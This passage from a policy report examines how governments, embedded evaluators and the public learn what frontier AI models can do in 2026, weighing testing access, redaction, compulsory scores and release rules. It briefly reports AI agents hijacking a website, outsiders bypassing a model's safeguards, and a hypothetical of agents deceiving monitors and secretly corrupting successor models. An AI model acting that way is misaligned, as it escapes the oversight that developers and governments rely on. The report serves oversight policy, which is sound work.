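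Licensing evaluators affects the quality of the evidence, because if anyone can call themselves an evaluator, a company can choose one that is easy to satisfy. The bipartisan House proposal for compulsory security audits would use accredited firms for this reason, though accreditation could also leave very few people qualified to do the work. A more restrictive bill, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence altogether, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). All these bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

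### What early access can correct

The arrangements in force in December 2026 differ most in whether a company can refuse and in who learns the result.

| Arrangement | Can a company refuse? | When testers get the model | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's agreements | Yes | Before or after release | The government and the developer |
| NSA framework | Yes | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Cleared officials, and developers "as appropriate" |
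| UK AISI | Yes | Often before release | The government and the developer; the public in selected reports |
| EU AI Office | Not without risking a fine | On request, usually after release | The Commission, in confidence |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Yes | During training or use | The company's directors |

When these arrangements work, they correct the errors officials are most likely to make. Officials who have test results do not have to rely on an old chatbot or a company's announcement. Just learning that an unreleased model exists also removes much of a company's ability to mislead them by saying nothing.

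A government can also give every developer's model the same test, which no single company can do. The public capability indexes try to do this, but only with models that outsiders can use. If CAISSI had tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month, with the same tools and computing budget, it could have told ministers and agency heads whether one company was pulling ahead. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had to judge this in August 2025 largely from products on sale.

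Early results help most with decisions that take time to carry out. If defenders learn that models can find flaws in hospital software, they can start repairs before criminals get similar models. These results are less useful for writing rules about schools, where the weaker models on free plans matter more.

### What testers miss

A government that relies on developers for access to models sees only what they choose to share. Refusing the American government would be riskier for a company than refusing the British one, because American officials are closer to the companies and can threaten them with other laws. The order still lets developers decide whether to give access, and even whether to ask the NSA if a model is covered.

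Evaluators also have little time. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, about as long as the executive order allows. That is enough to run a set of hacking challenges several times, but probably not to learn how a model behaves over months of work among thousands of other agents. Only during everyday use did OpenAI's staff find faults in an internal model that formal tests had not detected.

Money and people are scarcer still on the American side. Anthropic's search for flaws in the OpenBSD operating system cost just under $20,000, and 500 searches of that size would use up the centre's yearly budget. Companies could supply the computing free, but then the tester would owe them another favour. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. ABC News reports that the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST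 has run the centre since, according to Axios. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some people hope the move will bring the centre more influence and money.

A finding also applies only to the version tested. An institute that had tested the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview in March could have correctly told ministers that its hacking ability was close to GPT-5.5's. By the time they acted on that advice, partners would have had the much stronger April version. Testers can reduce the problem by asking for the final version and repeating a few tests on launch day, if they have the staff.

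Government access is weakest for models that developers use only internally. The NSA's 30-day period has a starting point only if the developer plans to release the model to anyone, and Anthropic had no such plan for its Model 2. Companies may show the government such models, and CAISI has tested some that stayed unreleased, but no American rule sets a deadline by which they must do so. As METR did, officials still depend on a company's invitation to examine the models that contribute most to building their successors.

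### Secrecy and dependence

Companies have the same good reasons for confidentiality here as in their reports to state regulators. Confidentiality also matters here because participation is voluntary. If a company feared that a tester would leak its methods or plans to rivals, it would share fewer models or share them later. The executive order therefore lets the government accept nondisclosure terms and limits on how it uses a model.

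The tests also need protection, because developers can train on public questions, even by accident. OpenAI suspected this had happened after Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. A classified benchmark avoids this problem.

These reasons apply to the questions and the flaws, but they are much weaker for an overall score, the date of a test or the fact that it took place. The American government has withheld results as well as methods. In June 2026 officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the new order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. The centre had not resumed the reports by November. It does issue advice on method, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things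 they otherwise couldn't.

The centre's website still features its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and test, but the findings on models that only the government can examine stay secret.

In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, questioned the pause. His office made a commercial argument for openness in a statement published with the letter, saying that more published research from the centre would help American companies that build models and benchmarks.

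Officials may also become too dependent on the companies they test. They need the companies' models and technical help, and often hire from the same small group of experts. A simple rule describes the pressure on a tester who can lose access. Publishing an unwelcome finding is worthwhile only if

b > pV

where b is the benefit to the public of publishing it, p is the added chance that the company stops lending models, and V is the value of all the future tests that would be lost. Suppose V is worth ten ordinary tests and p is 20%. The tester will then stay quiet about any finding worth less than two tests, even if nobody at the company has made a threat. A legal right to access brings p close to zero, which is the best argument for the European approach.

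Companies also partly depend on the testers. A favourable report from a respected institute is worth more to a company than its own advertising, especially if the institute is known to publish bad news too. AISI published its findings against Astra 25 days after launch, so at least one voluntary tester has been willing to embarrass a company that gives it access to models.

Pressure can come from the government too. The American centre must act as the industry's main contact and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad while it judges the industry's products. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, and critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress its findings. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that cuts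 to agencies and openness to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI. No altered test result has become public, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one while the reports are paused.

### Acting on evidence that others have not seen

If CAISI finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell the developer and other agencies, but it cannot block the release. The White House can ask a company to wait, as it did with GPT-5.6, or use a law written for another purpose, as it did with export controls on Fable 5. Secrecy may have prolonged that episode, because Anthropic could have compared Fable with weaker models sooner if officials had shared the evidence at the start.

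A lasting rule needs Congress, where most members have seen none of the test results and have had to ask the companies for basic facts. Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August 2026 for information about their security lapses. Both replied, but his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) complains that neither answer met the standard they had asked for. Two days later, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks. Irwin points out that the Senate was then in recess until 14 September, so missing evidence was only one reason Congress did nothing.

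Voters don't need to see classified test results to want caution, and nearly two thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too quickly. Secrecy does more harm when people have to judge a specific rule. Under Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. Someone deciding whether that standard is too high needs to know what the tests have found so far and how often testers and developers disagreed about the findings.

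The administration could brief members of Congress in private. They would understand the danger but could not explain it to voters or to colleagues outside the room, and an opponent could dismiss their warnings as easily as people dismissed warnings from the companies' own staff. A judge could also read the evidence in private, but the public would learn only that the government had blocked a popular product or that a court had refused to let it do so. Publishing an overall score on launch day would avoid much of this problem with little added risk, because attackers can try the model themselves from then on.

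## Ways to inform the public directly

When a government tests a model in secret, voters can't check the result themselves. Four proposals would inform them without relying on officials to share what they know. Outside evaluators could work inside the companies and publish their findings. A law could require companies to publish the scores of their internal models. Another law could stop a company from using a model for research until the public has had access to it. Journalists, legislators and voters could also get more direct experience with strong models.

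### Evaluators who work inside a company and publish

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on how a company monitors its models, which testers can't learn by testing the model alone.

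In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, and it planned to repeat the assessment at intervals whether or not a new product came out. In October 2026, METR proposed ways to tell the public more about loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The same month, it published the terms on which it assesses companies. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's work, but the terms allowed METR to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

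Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead examine that material and give the public their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

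METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the best test so far of how much the public learns this way. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions. It saw scores, training metrics and records of how staff used AI, but according to Brinsa it neither requested nor was given hands-on access to the unreleased models. It could publish its overall judgment, the index scores of those models and the dates when most employees received them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had to leave out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

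METR told readers what kinds of evidence were missing. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Without that disclosure, outsiders would not have known about the planned check.

But declaring a redaction does not limit how much a company can remove. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions and judged that disclosure would in each case have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. By November, Anthropic was redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had earlier asked its own model Mythos 5 to check a draft of the August risk report. The Next Web reports that the model flagged the removal of an entire incident as excessive because the report could have included a less detailed account.

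Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the case for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She gives three reasons:

- Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed safety methods with competitors in private, so they mostly learn about each other's work from what is public.
- Scientists outside the industry could join the argument about safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but gain much less than company staff from going faster.
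- Readers could judge the evaluators too. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly one and nobody will notice.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could. The assessment of Anthropic, six weeks after her essay, fell well short of that standard. This is probably because the attack was over, while details of how Anthropic speeds up its research were still very valuable to its rivals. Open evidence may therefore be hardest to get on the question where outsiders are furthest behind.

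Evaluators also disagree about what they should look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make safety claims and that evaluators verify or disprove them. Cotra thinks the companies' current claims are too vague for that, and wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and collecting evidence. Her approach seems better for judging how far ahead a company is, because companies make few precise claims about that.

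The most serious objection is that evaluators depend on the companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had also received a job offer from Anthropic. The person declined, METR disclosed the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. These are sensible precautions, but a company that dislikes a report can still choose not to invite the evaluator back.

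Requiring embedded evaluators by law would solve part of this problem, because a company could not end an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control of the overall pace. The public would gain most if the law also took the final decision about redactions away from the company. A judge or an agency could review redactions, or they could expire after six months, when most training secrets would have lost much of their value. Even without a new law, Congress could subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggests. Mowshowitz supports this suggestion and thinks members of Congress should read METR's full report.

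Companies can also reasonably worry about leaks, since one evaluator may hold several rivals' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and ran up a large bill, and that others probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. In February, before these incidents, METR (2026) explained that it limited knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who used code names for them. Embedding reduces the risk further if evaluators leave the evidence on the company's machines.

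### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need employees who can explain what the records mean. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Less than three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

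OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and did not link the dismissals to METR.

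The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Korbak tried to follow policies the company was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

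Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers are describing their own conduct. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, since someone who doesn't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. The researchers' request for clear written rules about such contacts therefore makes sense even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them.

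They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but OpenAI kept working with it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

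One of Apollo's terms limits what OpenAI staff can tell the public through the evaluator. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The term protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also lets the company delay a true warning that nobody can confirm from the records.

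Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. The agreements will also reveal little about how far ahead OpenAI's internal models are, because the first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Nobody has announced an assessment of OpenAI's research speed like the one at Anthropic.

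### Compulsory scores for internal models

A law could require every developer to publish each month the capability score of the strongest model its staff use and the date they first got access to it. At Anthropic's recent pace, models improve by about 2.4 index points a month, so the published score would usually be out of date by less than half the average gap between internal and public models. Even a few such scores can add much to public understanding of AI progress. In METR's assessment, a lasting acceleration looked more likely than a single jump only when the scores of unreleased models were included.

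Anthropic's redactions are good evidence that publishing scores does not help a company's rivals, although companies will object that publication does. Anthropic removed anything it thought could speed up other developers, yet it let METR publish the scores of four models it had not released. A score can spur competitors on by showing that something is possible, but it doesn't show them how to do it.

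Comparing companies would be harder because most of the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are its own, and another developer could choose tests that suit its models. The law would have to require the same tests for every developer, run by an outside body that kept the questions secret and replaced them once models could reliably answer them.

The public would also need to know how much of the developers' research AI is doing, because a capability score doesn't measure that. In 2025 METR urged the US government to measure how far the leading developers have automated their research. A policy blueprint from OpenAI would give the government's testing centre a similar job. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the duties listed in the blueprint have to be carried out in sequence, and that OpenAI has not spelled out the earlier steps. Agreeing on what to measure is surely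 one of those steps.

Staff surveys are a poor way to inform the public. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly.

Figures for coding can mislead too. Suppose coding takes up a share s of a researcher's time and AI makes it k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The researcher's work as a whole then speeds up by

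1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding was half the job and is now ten times faster, the whole job is only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would at most double the speed. Kwa used a similar limit to interpret Anthropic's published coding figures. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could increase the total amount of code only by a limited amount. A bigger increase would suggest that researchers had found new uses for code or were producing a lot of code that had little use. Kwa's colleagues disagreed about how to interpret the figures, so a newspaper reader would be unlikely to work out what they mean from a single percentage.

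A fixed set of real research problems would be easier to interpret. Anthropic already has such a test, based on problems from its past research. If every developer published each internal model's results on a test like this, and an evaluator checked that the problems stayed the same, outsiders could track progress from month to month. The test still wouldn't measure how well a model chooses what to research, which is harder to score.

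Compulsory publication might also discourage companies from running tests that could produce bad results. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR has acknowledged this danger. The law could name the required tests, so that a company would break it by skipping a test but not by getting a bad result. METR has also suggested that companies give more sensitive information only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. The public could then see the monthly score, and an evaluator could see the evidence behind it.

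### Public release before research use

Publishing a score tells people that a better model exists, but a release rule would also let them try it. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a better one. Patel would also require that the public have access to the model during the wait, so a company could use it to build a successor only after ordinary users had had access for at least 90 days.

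The title of Brinton's November post on the gap, *If it's not safe for the public*, suggests a simpler version without a fixed wait. Under it, a company that thought a model too dangerous for customers would not be allowed to use it to build another.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how much Patel's rule could slow a company down. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, came out on 9 June, so under the rule Anthropic could not have used Mythos 5 for research until 7 September. If the waiting period had paused for the 19 days when Fable was unavailable, the date would have been 26 September. By about then, most of Anthropic's staff already had Model 4. The company would have had to do much of that summer's research with an older model.

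The rule is meant partly to slow research. Patel also hopes that wide use would expose faults in alignment, alert the public and governments, and stop one company from building a hidden lead. No government has tried such a rule, so the evidence is indirect. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards within days of its release, which supports the idea that outsiders quickly find weaknesses a developer has missed.

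One objection to Patel's proposal is that some models are too dangerous to release. Under the proposal, companies could delay a release to build safeguards, but they could not use the model to develop its successor in the meantime. Patel argues that a company that can't trust its monitors to stop a customer from building a bioweapon also can't trust them to notice agents secretly corrupting the next model.

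That argument is strong for a model that deceives its monitors, but weaker for one that does what people ask. Such a model might be fairly safe with a few thousand known employees and very dangerous with a hundred million strangers, some of whom will try to misuse it. Patel calls the problems of public release a subset of those a company must solve before self-improvement. The two sets overlap, but resisting hostile users is a separate problem. Companies would also lose research time under the rule while they worked on safeguards, which would tempt them to hurry, so an outside evaluator would have to confirm that the safeguards were ready.

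**Theft and copying.** Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its parameters, so a public release doesn't hand them to thieves. But a company may have to run the model on its cloud partners' computers, which gives thieves more places to attack. Competitors can also copy some of a public model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to overtake American companies during their wait.

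Rivals not bound by the rule could still catch up. The best open-weight model, from a Chinese company, is about three months behind the best closed models on sale, almost exactly the length of Patel's waiting period. American developers would keep working with their older models during those months, so they would keep some of their lead. Still, the rule would be much easier to defend if China agreed to a similar one.

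A company could technically meet the rule by releasing a weakened model. OpenAI, for example, released a smaller o3 than the one it had previewed, under the same name. A company could also allow customers very little computing per answer, or charge a price that almost nobody would pay. Under Patel's own exception, the public version could refuse to do AI research, which would hide from the public the ability that makes the internal model so important.

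The rule would therefore have to define how similar the two versions must be. It could require the same parameters and a public score within, say, one index point of the internal score. It could also let evaluators test the blocked abilities and publish the results. Evaluators would need access to the company's records to check that nobody was using a newer model for research. Without the other two remedies, Patel's rule would be very hard to enforce.

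### Direct experience and better labels

Much of the public's error comes from unfamiliarity with models that are already available. For the lapsed free user in the earlier calculation, time away from AI and a weak plan mattered far more than the release lag. A legislature could give every member's office the best model on sale, and a newspaper could do the same for its reporters. Users should try the model on tasks from their own work, including long ones, because a few easy questions hardly distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

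Companies could demonstrate internal and restricted models to journalists and legislators, or give them supervised access. This would make the capability gap much more vivid than an index score does, but it would also be easy to manipulate. Suppose a model can complete an attack on a simulated network three times in ten, as Mythos did in the British institute's first tests. If a company makes five attempts and shows only the best, it has an 83% chance of showing a success (1 − 0.7^5). An audience that watches a single live attempt has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and may then wrongly conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

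A fair demonstration of an unreleased model would include every attempt at tasks chosen by an independent tester. The company should also run the same tasks on the best public model, because people who have used only a free chatbot may not realize that public models can already do some of what they are shown.

A company may also offer access to its newest AI as a favour to reporters who write about it kindly, or use a demonstration to lobby for a law it wants. Newsrooms could take turns or pool their access, as they do at events with limited space, and say in their stories who chose the tasks for the demonstration. Members of Congress could ask a government tester to run their demonstrations.

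The easiest improvement is to say which AI a claim is about. Even specialists forget to do this. METR's evaluation of GPT-5, for example, did not state clearly enough which exact model it covered. Sato, of METR, confirmed in a reply to a reader that it was "gpt-5-thinking" and agreed that specifying this would be good. OpenAI's system card had been clearer about this.

A useful label includes the model, the access tier, the date of the test and, if the user could choose one, the reasoning setting. A reporter could write, "We tested GPT-6 Luna on ChatGPT's free plan on 20 October 2026." Someone reading the article the next spring would know the result might be out of date, and a colleague could repeat the test. If the app does not show which model answered, the reporter can say so.

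Many readers who see a label won't know whether Luna is strong or weak. Adding a few words, such as "a smaller model than the one paying customers get", would fix this. Editors may find that too long for a headline, but it fits easily into the first few paragraphs. Labels can't tell readers about internal models, but they do stop people from mistaking a public model for the limit of what AI can do.

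### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Who learns what | How soon | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators who publish | Evaluators see internal evidence; the public gets their conclusions and whatever the company does not redact | At Anthropic, a week after eleven weeks of work | Dependence on the company, heavy redaction, leaks |
| Compulsory internal scores | Everyone learns how strong internal models are and how much research they can do | Within about a month, if reports are monthly | Tests that companies can game, or a spur to competitors |
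| Release before research use | Users learn what a model can do by using it | At least 90 days before it helps to build its successor | Misuse, copying, rushed safeguards, a weakened public version |
| Demonstrations and access | Journalists and legislators see what a strong model can do | The same day for public models; by invitation for others | Selected successes, favouritism, lobbying |
| Labels in news and research | Readers learn which model, tier and date a claim refers to | On publication | Readers may ignore them |

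Newsrooms could adopt labels immediately, without a new law. Compulsory scores would probably give the public the most information about internal models for the least danger, if someone independent checks them. Embedded evaluators could check the scores and look for faults that don't show up in them. The release rule would give people the most direct knowledge, but it would cost companies the most and give them the strongest reason to cheat.
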